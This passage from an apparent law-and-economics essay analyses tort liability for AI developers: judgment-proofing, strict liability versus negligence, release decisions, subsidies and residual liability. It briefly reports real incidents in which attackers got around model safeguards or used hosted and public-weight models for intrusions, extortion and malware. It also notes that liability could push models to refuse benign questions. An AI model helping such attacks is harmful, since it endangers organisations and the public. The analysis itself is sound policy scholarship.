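| Anthropic, late 2026 | Yes | Yes | In part, if it went bankrupt | In part |
| OpenAI, mid-2025 | Probably | Only with new investment | A small part | Very little |
| Mistral or Cohere, mid-2025 | Only with new investment | No | No | No |
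| Universities | A few of the richest | Hardly any | No | No |
| Individual modifiers | No | No | No | No |

### Why market value is not a fund for victims

Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion at its offer price, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That is about six times its cash. Most of the value beyond that cash is investors' estimate of future profits, which a catastrophe could destroy just when victims needed compensation. BP's shares lost about half their value in the ten weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, even though nobody was proposing to ban oil.

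A company can pay a huge sum out of future profits if its customers keep buying. In 1998 the largest American cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, which they funded largely by raising cigarette prices. An AI developer might do the same after a costly series of cyberattacks, but it could hardly do so if a disaster led governments to shut down its models.

A developer would also have little to auction. Anthropic spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026, because it rents most of its computing power. Its staff could leave for a competitor, and Trout points out that California, where many of them work, does not enforce noncompete agreements. The weights of a private model might sell for a good price, though a court might hesitate to sell a model that had just helped cause a catastrophe. Public weights would sell for nothing,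 since anyone can already copy them.

### Future profits and the race for market share

Trout concludes that inability to pay is not the main reason AI developers take too little care, a surprising result that goes against Trout's earlier work. In the standard model, a firm cares only about the money it has now. Real firms also care about future profits and things other than money. Trout does not think Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents.

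Trout thinks developers are driven by a race for a market that they expect to be enormous. Investors had valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times. OpenAI was spending roughly 150 percent of its revenue on research and development. Trout also blames overconfident founders and the fact that when a firm pays for safety research, its competitors share the benefits.

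Counting future profits improves on the simple model. Owners who would lose their company to a judgment stand to lose its whole value, V, not just its present assets, A. For Anthropic, that raises the amount at risk from about $240 billion to about $1.5 trillion. It also explains Trout's intuition about Altman and Musk, since owners who already have $300 billion at risk will not change course over another $20 billion.

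But V also caps what the owners can lose. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion has a model that could cause $10 trillion of harm, and another month of testing would cut the chance of that harm by half a percentage point. The delay would reduce society's expected losses by $50 billion, but the owners' by only $7.5 billion. If it would also cost the owners $15 billion in business lost to rivals, they will release the model now. Owners who could pay the full $10 trillion would wait despite losing that business.

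For a $20 billion harm, the same month of testing would save $100 million in expected damages, and the pressure to release first would easily outweigh that saving. Trout is right that more assets would not help in this case. Much of the $15 billion would also go to competitors, so it would not be a loss to society. Even a firm able to compensate every victim may therefore release too early. Trout's objection works well for harms that a company would survive, but for harms that would end the company, the race and the shortage of assets make each other worse.

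### Putting assets out of reach

Firms can also arrange to have less to lose. New York taxi accidents rose by 41 percent in the 1990s, and *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) explains why many victims could not collect. A taxi owner's main asset was the medallion, a licence worth about $275,000. Owners borrowed heavily against their medallions, which gave lenders first claim on them, ahead of accident victims. Owners of large fleets also split them into small companies with two or three medallions each.

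In an example from Che and Spier with smaller numbers, an owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion and will earn $200 from the taxi. There is a 10 percent chance of an accident that does $1,000 of harm. If the loan is secured, the lender takes the medallion after an accident and the victims get only the $200. If the victims rank first, they get the full $500 and the lender gets nothing, so the lender makes up for the risk by demanding about $333 when there is no accident. The owner expects to make $180 with the secured loan and $150 if the victims rank first, and the $30 difference comes entirely from the victims.

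The secured loan can also make the owner more careful. Suppose the chance of an accident is 20 percent, and the owner can cut it to 10 percent through effort that costs the owner the equivalent of $18. With the secured loan, the owner has $200 to lose, so the effort saves $20 on average and is worth making. With the more expensive loan, the owner has only $167 to lose, so the effort saves $16.70 on average, which is less than it costs.

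But the owner won't stop at $300. The owner can also borrow against the $200 of earnings and spend the money, which leaves the victims nothing and the owner no reason to take care. Ranking victims ahead of every lender would prevent this but would bring back the higher interest rate. Making the lender pay the rest of the damages would raise the rate further. Che and Spier prefer to let lenders rank first up to a fixed limit, $300 in this case, and to rank victims ahead of any debt above it.

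Victims also could not normally seize the AI chips a developer uses if another company owned them. According to the newsletter Augment Pulse, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have been arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Firms use such arrangements for ordinary financial reasons, and nothing suggests that fear of lawsuits motivated this one, but the effect on victims would be the same.

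A firm can also move dangerous work to a smaller company. In a 1990 study cited by Che and Spier, Ringleb and Wiggins attributed a 20 percent rise in the number of small American corporations between 1967 and 1980 to large companies moving risky activities into small ones. Much else changed in the American economy over those years, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

Oil shipping offers mixed evidence on whether companies restructure to avoid liability. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the Exxon Valdez spill, made the owners and operators of tankers strictly liable for spills up to a limit, and removed the limit in cases such as gross negligence. An oil company could reduce its exposure by hiring someone else's tanker. That year, after a spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the French company Elf Aquitaine decided to give up ownership of its oil before shipping it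 to American refineries. Che and Spier also cite a 2002 study by Brooks, who found that oil companies on the whole brought more of their operations in-house as liability increased. Perhaps they worried that a cheap contractor would cause a spill that could still ruin their reputation.

An AI developer could copy the taxi fleets by setting up a separate company to train and publish each model. The company would need a lot of money to train a leading model, but none after publishing the weights, since the model would run on other people's computers. By the time a victim won a judgment, the company might have spent everything it had.

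### Developers in other countries

Some developers have money that a court cannot reach. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, and an American victim suing one of these companies at home would first have to show that the court had jurisdiction over it. Posting a model for anyone in the world to download may not be enough to establish jurisdiction. If the court accepted the case and the company ignored it, the victim could win by default but would still have to collect the money.

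The easiest assets to collect are those outside China, such as foreign bank accounts, payments due from foreign customers and shares in foreign subsidiaries. Alibaba, which has published many open-weight models, does business in many countries. A startup that sells only in China and gives its weights away to foreign users may have no assets abroad to seize.

Otherwise the victim would have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. Chinese courts do this under a treaty, or when they are satisfied that the other country's courts would do the same for a Chinese judgment. China has such treaties with some European countries, including France, Italy and Spain, but not with the United States. In 2017 a court in Wuhan nevertheless enforced a Californian judgment, pointing out that a federal court in California had earlier enforced a Chinese judgment over a helicopter crash.

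The Wuhan case involved less than $150,000. A Chinese court can refuse a foreign judgment that it considers harmful to China's sovereignty, security or public interest, and guidance from the country's highest court allows judges to reject damages that greatly exceed the actual loss. A Chinese court seems unlikely to enforce a $20 billion judgment against one of the country's leading AI companies.

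Foreign victims therefore depend on the assets a Chinese developer keeps abroad for payment. A company with $50 billion in China and $200 million abroad has about as much to lose from an American lawsuit as a company worth $200 million. It may have more to lose if it hopes to sell to Americans or Europeans later, since an unpaid judgment would put that future income at risk.

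## Does liability reach the decision to release, or only the care taken?

The firms in the $200 billion example had already decided to release their model and chose only how much safety work to do first. But even the comprehensive safety regime leaves a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, which a developer can remove only by not releasing the model. The threat of damages will affect the decision to release only if the developer expects to pay for harm that its precautions fail to prevent.

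### Why careful drivers drive too much

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, illustrated the difference between the two rules with the example of drivers who put pedestrians at risk. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Drivers therefore ignore the danger to pedestrians when deciding how much to drive, and some will go out on a whim even though each extra mile adds to the expected number of accidents. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident they cause, so they make only the trips that are worth more to them than the expected harm.

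Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a car trip. Driving carefully costs the driver the equivalent of $50 and still leaves $70 of expected harm to others, so the trip is good for society only if it is worth more than $120 to the driver. Under strict liability, the driver pays for the harm and so takes the trip only if it is worth more than $120. Under negligence, a careful driver doesn't pay for the harm and so takes any trip worth more than $50, even though a trip worth $80 leaves society $40 worse off.

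In the 1980 model, an injurer chooses a level of care, x, and an activity level, y, such as miles driven. Each unit of activity does expected harm l(x), and the injurer's own benefit, after subtracting the cost of care, is a(x, y). Society does best when the injurer maximizes

a(x, y) − y·l(x).

A strictly liable injurer expects to pay y·l(x) in damages, so it maximizes this same quantity, a(x, y) − y·l(x). Under negligence, the injurer takes due care, owes nothing, and chooses y to maximize a(x, y) alone. It therefore increases its activity until one more unit is worth nothing to it. The result assumes that injurers can pay and that victims cannot affect the risk.

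For businesses, the effect works through prices. If taxi drivers are strictly liable, fares rise by the expected harm to pedestrians and people take fewer taxis. Under negligence, fares leave out that harm and people take too many.

The same gap exists for other choices that courts do not examine. Shavell's example is how much a firm spends on research into safer technology. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that negligence would require AI developers only to use well-established safety practices, while strict liability would give them a financial reason to look for better ones.

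If victims can also reduce the risk, no liability rule leads both injurers and victims to choose the right activity level. Shavell proved that each side does so only if it bears all of the harm, and they cannot both bear all of it. A hospital that expects full compensation for a cyberattack, for example, has less reason to keep old records offline. Shavell later argued that the injurer's choices usually matter more, partly because people try to avoid injury whether or not anyone would compensate them, but accepted that this reason does not apply when only property is at risk. Many cyberattacks do mainly financial damage, so the advantage of strict liability may be smaller for them than for a biological attack.

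### What activity means for a model

A hosted model's activity level, like a taxi firm's, depends on how many requests the developer serves, to how many customers, and for how long. A careful host might serve 10 billion requests a year and still have $100 million of expected harm from the misuse it fails to stop, or one cent per request. Under strict liability, the host would raise its price by about a cent per request or stop serving the riskiest uses. Under negligence, it has no reason to do either unless a court would treat serving the risky uses as a lack of care. Refusing the riskiest tenth of requests could reasonably count as more care or as less activity.

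Publishing the weights is a single decision, so y is either zero or one. Other people then decide how many requests the model answers. Shavell notes that strict liability may have no effect on participation in a valuable activity if the choice is all or nothing, because the injurer cannot respond by doing a little less. A host that expects to pay more in damages can drop its least valuable business, but a publisher of weights will decide against release only if the expected cost exceeds its entire gain.

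### The release decision in numbers

In the $200 billion example, a developer with ample assets would adopt the comprehensive regime. Releasing the model would then cost society $200 million in safety work and $200 million in expected remaining harm, or $400 million in total. Under strict liability, the developer bears both costs, so it releases the model only if it expects to gain more than $400 million. If courts apply negligence and treat the comprehensive regime as due care, the developer pays only for the safety work, so it releases the model if it expects to gain more than $200 million. Gain here means everything the developer gets from the release, including any benefit to its reputation, before subtracting safety costs.

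If the developer would gain $300 million and nobody else benefits, the release costs society $100 million more than it is worth. Strict liability prevents this release, but negligence allows it.

Suppose the release also brings $300 million of benefits to other people, such as academics who study the model and companies whose software becomes safer. The total benefit is then $600 million, so society is $200 million better off. Negligence allows the release, but strict liability deters it because the developer would have to bear $400 million in expected costs to gain $300 million.

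If other people gain B, in millions of dollars, society should want the release whenever the developer's own gain is more than 400 − B. Strict liability sets the threshold at 400 regardless of B, which is too high by B. Negligence sets it at 200, which is right only if B equals the remaining harm of 200. Strict liability comes closer to the right threshold when B is below 100, and negligence comes closer when B is above 100.

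A lax standard of care makes the problem with negligence much worse. If courts required only the advanced regime, the developer would release the model for any gain above $50 million, even though the expected cost to society would be $1.05 billion. In Shavell's model, courts that apply negligence should generally demand more care than would otherwise be efficient, because the extra expense also discourages the activity.

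### When the developer cannot pay

Under strict liability, only a developer that can pay for the harm needs a gain above $400 million to justify releasing the model. The firm with $5 billion takes only basic precautions, at an expected cost of $60 million, so it releases the model for any gain above that. The expected cost to society of that release is $2.01 billion.

The table repeats the calculation for other firms, in millions of dollars, with the comprehensive regime as due care.

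| Firm's assets | Gain needed for release, strict liability | Gain needed for release, negligence | Expected cost to society if it releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 10 | 10 | 4,000 |
| $5 billion | 60 | 60 | 2,010 |
| $20 billion | 150 | 150 | 1,050 |
| $40 billion | 240 | 200 | 400 |
| $200 billion or more | 400 | 200 | 400 |

Poorer firms will release the model for a smaller gain, and their releases do more expected harm. Firms with less than $30 billion ignore the standard of due care, so strict liability and negligence have identical effects on them. For richer firms, strict liability discourages release more than negligence does, but it has its full effect only on those with at least $200 billion.

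If due care instead means the advanced regime, the $5 billion firm complies, and the hurdle under negligence falls from $60 million to $50 million. Strict liability would then discourage release slightly more, but any release under it would carry twice the expected harm of a release under negligence. The activity-level argument for strict liability therefore has almost no force for this firm.

Counting benefits to others does not change the result either. When a rich developer released the model, gains of $300 million for itself and $300 million for others made the release worthwhile. If the $5 billion firm releases it with basic precautions, the same gains leave society $1.41 billion worse off.

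### Can a court condemn the release itself?

These calculations assume that a court applying negligence never asks whether a careful developer should have released the model at all. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to ask whether an AI company used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system. Similarly, if someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver could have taken a lighter car.

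In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines that OpenAI runs all the standard tests on a model before releasing it, and someone then gets around its safeguards and uses it to run an enormous internet scam. He thinks OpenAI would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. He also thinks it may be responsible to release a dangerous enough model only once better safeguards exist.

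According to Ramakrishnan, Weil went further in a July 2026 manuscript. Weil argued that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" on failures caused by behavior that scientists cannot currently predict or prevent, because a court cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken.

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil has the law wrong. One can describe the release of a model with a substantial remaining risk as too much activity or as too little care in releasing models, and he finds the second description more natural. He also cites judges who were willing to condemn an activity outright. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, Pennsylvania's highest court said that a company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground,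 Lord Reid said that a club that could not play there without creating a substantial risk should not play there at all.

The cases show that a court can consider whether the defendant should have gone ahead at all, but that liability on this ground is hard to establish. The cricket club won because the judges thought the risk was very small. A drug whose risks exceed its benefits for every patient is an easy case for liability. An AI model that can help a criminal attack a power grid is a harder case, because it may be useful to millions of other people.

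Shavell's account of why courts ignore activity levels is consistent with either answer. A court would have to decide how many miles a person should drive, or how much an industry should produce, and it rarely knows enough to do so. Shavell expected courts to make an exception where they could easily tell what the level should be.

Negligence can probably reach the decision to publish a model's weights more easily than it can reach the scale of a hosted service. Publishing seems closer to selling a drug than to driving, because one company makes one large decision and probably keeps records of what it knew at the time. Asking whether a host should have served its next billion requests is more like asking how much someone should have driven.

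Ramakrishnan also argues that judges tolerate unnecessary driving because social norms permit it, and that no such norm permits a company to release a system that might do serious harm in ways the company cannot predict. Juries would be unlikely to draw an economist's distinction between care and activity. Under California's standard instructions, jurors only have to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

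He has found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and alleged that its chatbot had encouraged him, OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and built in safeguards. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a developer that points to its testing and safeguards is asking the court to judge how careful it was. If the court accepts that defense, it may never consider whether the developer should have released the model.

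Ramakrishnan's strongest examples involve models that misbehave on their own, by encouraging suicide or stealing. He is more protective of developers when a criminal misuses a model. He does not want to make developers immune, but he suggests that judges should perhaps screen such claims closely and often dismiss them early, so that the fear of lawsuits does not keep useful abilities off the market. If judges followed that advice, negligence liability would discourage release least when the danger comes from misuse.

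One way to put the disagreement is to let r be the probability that a court finds the release itself negligent, even though the developer adopted the comprehensive regime. The developer's expected cost, in millions of dollars, is then

200 + 200r.

The hurdle is $200 million if r is zero, as Weil's argument implies, and $400 million if r is one, the same as under strict liability. A developer that would gain $300 million from release withholds the model only if r is above one half.

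A court that made no mistakes would do better than strict liability, because it would condemn the release that benefited nobody else and excuse the one that brought others $300 million. But the court would have to decide, after a $200 billion catastrophe, whether the benefits to others had exceeded $100 million. A jury might then condemn almost any release, which would make negligence work much like strict liability. After an ordinary online scam, r is probably low for a developer that followed accepted practice. Weil's argument therefore seems stronger for everyday misuse, and Ramakrishnan's for catastrophes.

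### Benefits to other people

Ramakrishnan, citing a 2008 article by the legal scholar Keith Hylton, objects that strict liability ignores benefits to others, and thinks this objection is especially strong for AI models. He compares them to computers and the internet, which have so many uses that they probably benefit many people who never pay for them. He also thinks liability has probably driven some vaccine makers out of the market, and cites research finding that vaccine development flourished after Congress shielded manufacturers from it.

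An old reply is that a business should close if it cannot pay for the damage it does, a view an English court took of dangerous machines in 1880. That rule is right for the release that benefits only the developer, but wrong for the release that is worth $300 million to others.

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, starts from the premise that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable AI, while third parties bear most of the risk. He argues that strict liability would slow AI down only when the expected damages began to rival the benefits, because until then developers would be willing to pay the damages and customers would be willing to pay higher prices. If he is right, strict liability will not often block a worthwhile release.

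The premise is plausible for a model that a company sells to other businesses. But a customer's benefit affects the developer's decision only if the customer pays for it, and people who download public weights usually pay nothing. A developer who publishes weights may therefore gain little while others benefit greatly, and strict liability can easily deter the release even when it is worthwhile overall.

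### Would a subsidy solve the problem?

Shavell illustrates the case for a subsidy with a blasting firm. Each job causes $5,000 of expected harm and $1,000 of benefits to outsiders, so the price of a job should rise by $4,000. Strict liability alone raises it by $5,000, while negligence does not raise it at all. Combining strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy produces the correct increase. Without a subsidy, Shavell accepts that either rule might be better, depending in part on the size of the harm and the benefits.

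The same method works for the release of a model if the government can tell beforehand which releases will benefit others. A $300 million subsidy for the release that benefits others lowers the developer's hurdle from $400 million to $100 million, so the developer releases the model. The release that benefits nobody else gets no subsidy and does not happen. If the government couldn't tell the two apart and paid each developer the average of $150 million, both would release their models, and if it paid each less than $100 million, neither would.

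The subsidies Weil has in mind include grants, tax credits and prizes, and he notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to them. He calls letting developers escape the cost of their risks a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy."

This is a good criticism of negligence. In the example, negligence spares a careful developer $200 million because that is the expected harm that remains, regardless of how much good the model does. If two models were equally useful and cost the same to make reasonably safe, the developer of the more dangerous one would receive the larger subsidy. Weil accepts that sparing developers could make sense if liability would destroy outside benefits worth more than the harm it prevented, and if the government had no more precise way to reward those benefits.

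Ramakrishnan in effect argues that the second condition holds. He doubts that a government could measure the outside benefits even of cars, and AI models have far more uses. He also replies that a general subsidy would not stop developers from disabling useful functions, which applies to everyday questions as well as requests for code. If a developer has to pay whenever someone uses the model's answer about doses of a common medicine to harm themselves, the developer may make the model refuse such questions far too often.

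The same problem could arise with a function that finds flaws in software. Say each use is worth $5 to the user, earns the developer an extra 10 cents and causes 50 cents of expected harm to strangers. Society gains $4.50 per use, but a strictly liable developer loses 40 cents, so it switches the function off. A $1 billion general grant would not change that decision, because the developer would get the money either way. The government would have to pay the developer more than 40 cents per use, and work out a similar payment for every other function worth keeping.

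The developer could instead charge for the function. A company that gets $5 of value from a search for flaws should be willing to pay another 50 cents to cover the risk, so the developer could keep offering the function without a subsidy. Ramakrishnan's reply is therefore strongest when the developer cannot charge for each use, as with public weights, or when much of the benefit goes to people other than the user.

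He also considers having the government pay afterwards, when a useful function turns out to have hurt someone. He says this would amount to public compensation for people injured by AI, and that making them prove a case against the developer first would be wasteful. He concedes that negligence liability can also make developers too cautious, since courts make mistakes and even a successful defense costs money, but judges can limit this by dismissing weak claims early.

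Shavell and Weil are right that benefits to others do not make negligence the better rule in principle. But a court cannot create the subsidy, and Ramakrishnan concludes that until a targeted one exists, courts have good reason not to impose strict liability on activities with large outside benefits. In the example, that conclusion holds only if the outside benefits exceed half of the expected harm that remains after due care. If careful release still left a 1 percent chance of a $200 billion catastrophe, the remaining expected harm would be $2 billion, and the outside benefits would have to exceed $1 billion for the hurdle under negligence to be closer to the right one than the hurdle under strict liability. The case for strict liability is therefore strongest for models that remain very dangerous after all reasonable precautions.

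A subsidy also makes matters worse if the developer cannot pay for the harm. The $5 billion firm already releases its model for any gain above $60 million. If the government paid it $300 million for the model's benefits to others, it would release the model even with no other earnings, at an expected cost to society of $2.01 billion.

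## What can liability do when the attacker cannot be found or cannot pay?

The calculations so far assume that the developer is the only defendant and that victims always find it and win. But when someone misuses a model, the obvious person to sue is the attacker. Suppose an attacker uses a model to write software that locks a hospital's computers, and the hospital loses $50 million. The hospital may never find out who did it, or it may learn that the attacker was a teenager with $300. It may also be unable to show which model the attacker used.

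If the attacker cannot be found or cannot pay, the hospital can still try to sue the developer, which raises the question of whether the developer should pay in the attacker's place. If nobody can identify the model used in the attack, the hospital has no developer to sue, so every developer can expect to avoid paying for some of the harm its model does.

### Escaping suit and being unable to pay

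Summers's *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* analysed a simple model in which injurers are risk-neutral and cannot buy liability insurance. In this model, the reason an injurer expects to pay less than the full harm does not affect how much care it takes. An injurer with assets A that could do harm H takes as much care as one that could pay in full but has only a probability q = A/H of being held liable. For example, a firm worth $100 million that could do $1 billion of harm takes as much care as a firm that could pay the full $1 billion but escapes liability nine times out of ten.

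Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that escaping liability and being unable to pay are no longer equivalent in more realistic cases. The chance of escape reduces every expected payment by the same proportion, whereas limited assets reduce only the payments that exceed them.

When precautions reduce the size of the harm, limited assets and a chance of escaping liability can together discourage a host from taking them, even if neither would alone. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone uses a host's model for a major attack. The attack would do $200 million of harm, but a response team costing $5 million would limit the harm to $50 million. A host that can pay the full damages, but is held liable only half the time, hires the team because doing so cuts its total expected cost from $10 million to $7.5 million. A host worth $120 million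 that is always held liable also hires the team, since its expected cost falls from $12 million to $10 million. But if the $120 million host escapes liability half the time, its expected cost is $6 million without the team and $7.5 million with it, so it doesn't hire the team.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also find a case in which bankruptcy and escape offset each other. When the prospect of bankruptcy leads a firm to overspend on care, a chance of escaping liability reduces its spending. In their worked case, care stays at or above the best level as long as q, the chance that the firm does not escape, is at least 1/(1 + p(x*)), where p(x*) is the chance of harm at the best level of care. If that chance of harm is 2 percent, q has to be at least 98 percent, so the offset hardly matters for rare attacks.

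Their result on negligence matters more. In the earlier example with $100 million of harm, moderate care costs $3 million and cuts the chance of harm from 15 to 10 percent. Under strict liability, the developer takes that care only if q is at least 60 percent. Under negligence, moderate care removes all liability, so a q of 20 percent is enough. But a negligent defendant can often argue that the harm would have happened even with due care. If that defense succeeds, a developer that took no care pays only for the extra 5 percentage points of risk, and the required q rises back to 60 percent.

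With the same defence available, negligence no longer leads the $5 billion developer to adopt the advanced safety regime. The firm adopted it because staying with the basic regime exposed it to $50 million in expected damages. If it owes nothing for catastrophes that the advanced regime would also have failed to prevent, its expected damages fall to $25 million. The basic regime then costs it $35 million in total, against $50 million for the advanced one, so it stays with the basic regime. It is hard to say how often the defence would succeed, because someone would have to show whether a determined attacker could have beaten the better safeguards too.

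### Making the manufacturer pay the shortfall

Under residual liability, another party is liable for any damages the primary wrongdoer does not pay. In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) worked out when the maker of a dangerous product should bear this liability, using guns as their main example.

In their model, many manufacturers compete to sell the same kind of product. A manufacturer spends x per unit on safety, which buyers can see, and a user spends y on precautions, which the manufacturer can neither see nor control. Each unit injures a stranger with probability p(x, y), and an injury does harm H. Users have assets w, and manufacturers can always pay. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of making the product plus the damages the manufacturer expects to owe.

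Hay and Spier show that the law should hold only users liable if they can pay for all the harm. Users will then be careful, and they will pay extra for a safer product because it reduces the damages they expect to owe. They also won't buy too much of the product, since their costs include the harm to strangers. If the manufacturer paid the damages instead, users would lose this reason to be careful. Suppose a user can cut the chance of a $1,000 accident from 10 to 5 percent with effort worth $30. A liable user will make the effort because it saves $50 in expected damages, but if the manufacturer is liable, the user saves nothing and won't make it.

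A user with only $400 would save $20 and would not bother either. Such users also want cheap, dangerous products, and they buy too many of them. If all users are alike and cannot pay in full, residual liability is the best form of strict liability. The user pays first, up to w, and the manufacturer pays the remaining H − w. The manufacturer adds its expected share to the price, so each unit costs the user

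x + p(x, y)(H − w) + y + p(x, y)w = x + y + p(x, y)H,

which is the full cost to society. Manufacturers therefore choose the right safety features, given how users behave, and users buy the right amount. The users' own precautions remain too low, but they would be lower still if the manufacturer paid everything. A tax on the product could also correct the amount people buy, but by itself it would give manufacturers no reason to make the product safer.

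The result can fail when users differ in how much harm they do. In one of Hay and Spier's examples, a product costs $10 to make. Out of every 100 people, 99 do no harm with it and value it at $12.99. The other person does $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. If only users are liable, and none of them can pay, the price is $10 and everyone buys. Society gains about $296, counting the harmful buyer's benefit and subtracting the harm. Under residual liability, the average harm adds $3 to the price. At $13 the harmless users stop buying, which leaves only the harmful one. The price then rises to $310, and the total gain falls to one cent.

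Residual liability can be worse than leaving liability with users, because the manufacturer's costs reflect the average harm its buyers do, while the buyers who leave when the price rises are the harmless ones. If harmful buyers were more sensitive to price than harmless ones, residual liability would always be better.

When buyers differ in wealth, residual liability, which makes the manufacturer pay the damages a buyer cannot, can lead to overspending on safety features. Suppose the right safety features cost $10, and the product still does $20 of expected harm when a penniless buyer uses it carelessly. Under residual liability, it has to sell for $30. Buyers who can pay their own damages should get it for $10, but the manufacturer cannot tell who they are, and penniless buyers would also take the $10 version. Competition therefore leads manufacturers to offer wealthy buyers a version with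 $30 worth of safety features for $30. Penniless buyers gain nothing by switching to it, while wealthy buyers benefit because the extra features reduce the damages they expect to pay. But the extra $20 of features prevents less than $20 of harm. Residual liability is still worth having if enough users are penniless, but it does more harm than good if most can pay.

### An attacker is not a careless customer

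Hay and Spier think their framework also covers intentional harm. Even a criminal can avoid needless damage or look for honest work, and liability gives gun owners a reason to lock up guns that criminals might steal. A company that leaves the password to its AI account exposed is much like a careless gun owner. Hay and Spier also note that a user who is unlikely to be held responsible behaves much like one with no money, so the framework can cover an attacker who cannot be found.

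For most attackers, though, w is close to zero, so the threat of damages does not deter them and the shortfall is almost the whole harm. Residual liability for the misuse of an AI model would in practice be close to strict liability for the developer, with the effects on care and release already described. It would also be limited by the developer's own lack of assets, which Hay and Spier assume away.

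Attackers probably also care less about price than other users. An extra $100 a month will deter a student but not an extortionist who hopes for a $500,000 ransom. In that case, residual liability can drive away harmless buyers while attackers keep buying.

But that result depends on counting the harmful buyer's $310.01 as a benefit to society, and Hay and Spier accept that how to treat a criminal's gains is debatable. If we count only everyone else, the 99 harmless buyers gain $296.01 when users alone are liable and the victims lose $300, a net loss of $3.99. Under residual liability, the victims receive full compensation and nobody else gains or loses, so residual liability comes out $3.99 ahead.

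Hay and Spier's example also assumes that the manufacturer can do nothing to prevent the harm. But a host can keep some attackers out by screening its users, without charging students more. Hay and Spier contrast manufacturers, who usually lose control of a product once they sell it, with employers, who can supervise and dismiss the people whose harm they pay for. A host is more like an employer in this respect. This control is therefore the best argument for making a host liable for attacks. The effect on price is secondary, and there is no price to raise when a model is free to download.

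How far responsibility for an attack should extend is an open question. Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City with fertilizer and diesel fuel in a rented truck, killing 168 people. Should the fertilizer company, the fuel company and the truck company all have paid? An attack with an AI model might similarly involve the original developer, a modifier who removed the safeguards and a company that rented out the computers.

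### What investigators can trace

Under hosted access, investigators can often trace an attack to a model but seldom to a person who could be made to pay damages. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. The company found and closed the accounts, notified the affected organizations, and attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. A victim would therefore know which developer to sue but would have little hope of collecting damages from the hackers.

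Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic closed the accounts but named nobody. In February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli company, reported that someone had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies. Its researchers had recovered the attacker's conversations with the model but did not identify who it was.

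Finding the attacker may not help the victims much if the attacker cannot pay. In February 2025 Japanese police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 on suspicion of breaking into the systems of Rakuten Mobile, a phone company, using a program they had written with help from ChatGPT. The boys probably had little money.

In both of Anthropic's reports, the evidence came from the company a victim might want to sue. A host that expects to pay for every attack it discloses has a reason to disclose fewer. And if a hospital doesn't know which model an attacker used, it has little basis for demanding any particular host's records.

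When a model's weights are public, tracing an attack depends on what the attacker leaves behind. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that used Qwen2.5-Coder, a public-weight model from Alibaba, to generate commands to run on infected computers. The malware sent its requests to a copy on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts public models, so investigators could see which model it used. They linked the malware with moderate confidence to hackers associated with Russian military intelligence.

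A month later the security company ESET found ransomware that used one of OpenAI's public-weight models, gpt-oss-20b, through software that people can run on their own machines. ESET could identify the model because the ransomware contained the instructions for it. ESET learned who wrote the program only when researchers at New York University said it was their experiment.

Both programs had to consult a model while they ran. An attacker who runs public weights at home, asks for a piece of malware and sends only the finished program leaves much less evidence. The program itself may hold some clues. Tamas Bisztray and colleagues reported in 2025 that a classifier could tell which of five leading models had written a C program about 95 percent of the time. But the classifier chose from a short list, and nobody was trying to fool it. A real attacker might use a modified model, mix the work of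 several models or rewrite the code.

None of this evidence gives a value for q. The reports describe attacks that somebody noticed and traced, and nobody knows how many others there were. Still, q seems likely to be much higher for hosted models than for public weights on a private machine. It is probably also higher for a catastrophe than for an ordinary scam, because governments would investigate one much harder.

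### Multiplying the damages

In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) propose raising damages when courts do hold an injurer liable, to make up for the times injurers escape liability. If courts hold a developer liable with probability q for a harm H, they should set damages at H/q. For example, a developer held liable for only a quarter of the attacks on hospitals, each causing $50 million in harm, should pay $200 million each time it is held liable. It then expects to pay $50 million per attack, so it has the same incentive to take care as if it never escaped liability.

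To deter harm, Polinsky and Shavell would ordinarily award punitive damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. American courts put more weight on how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was and how rich the defendant is. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, a developer whose model is hard to trace might owe several times the harm even if it did nothing shocking, while one that behaved badly but was easy to identify might owe only the harm itself. Weil's proposal to charge punitive damages for catastrophes that have not happened has a different purpose.

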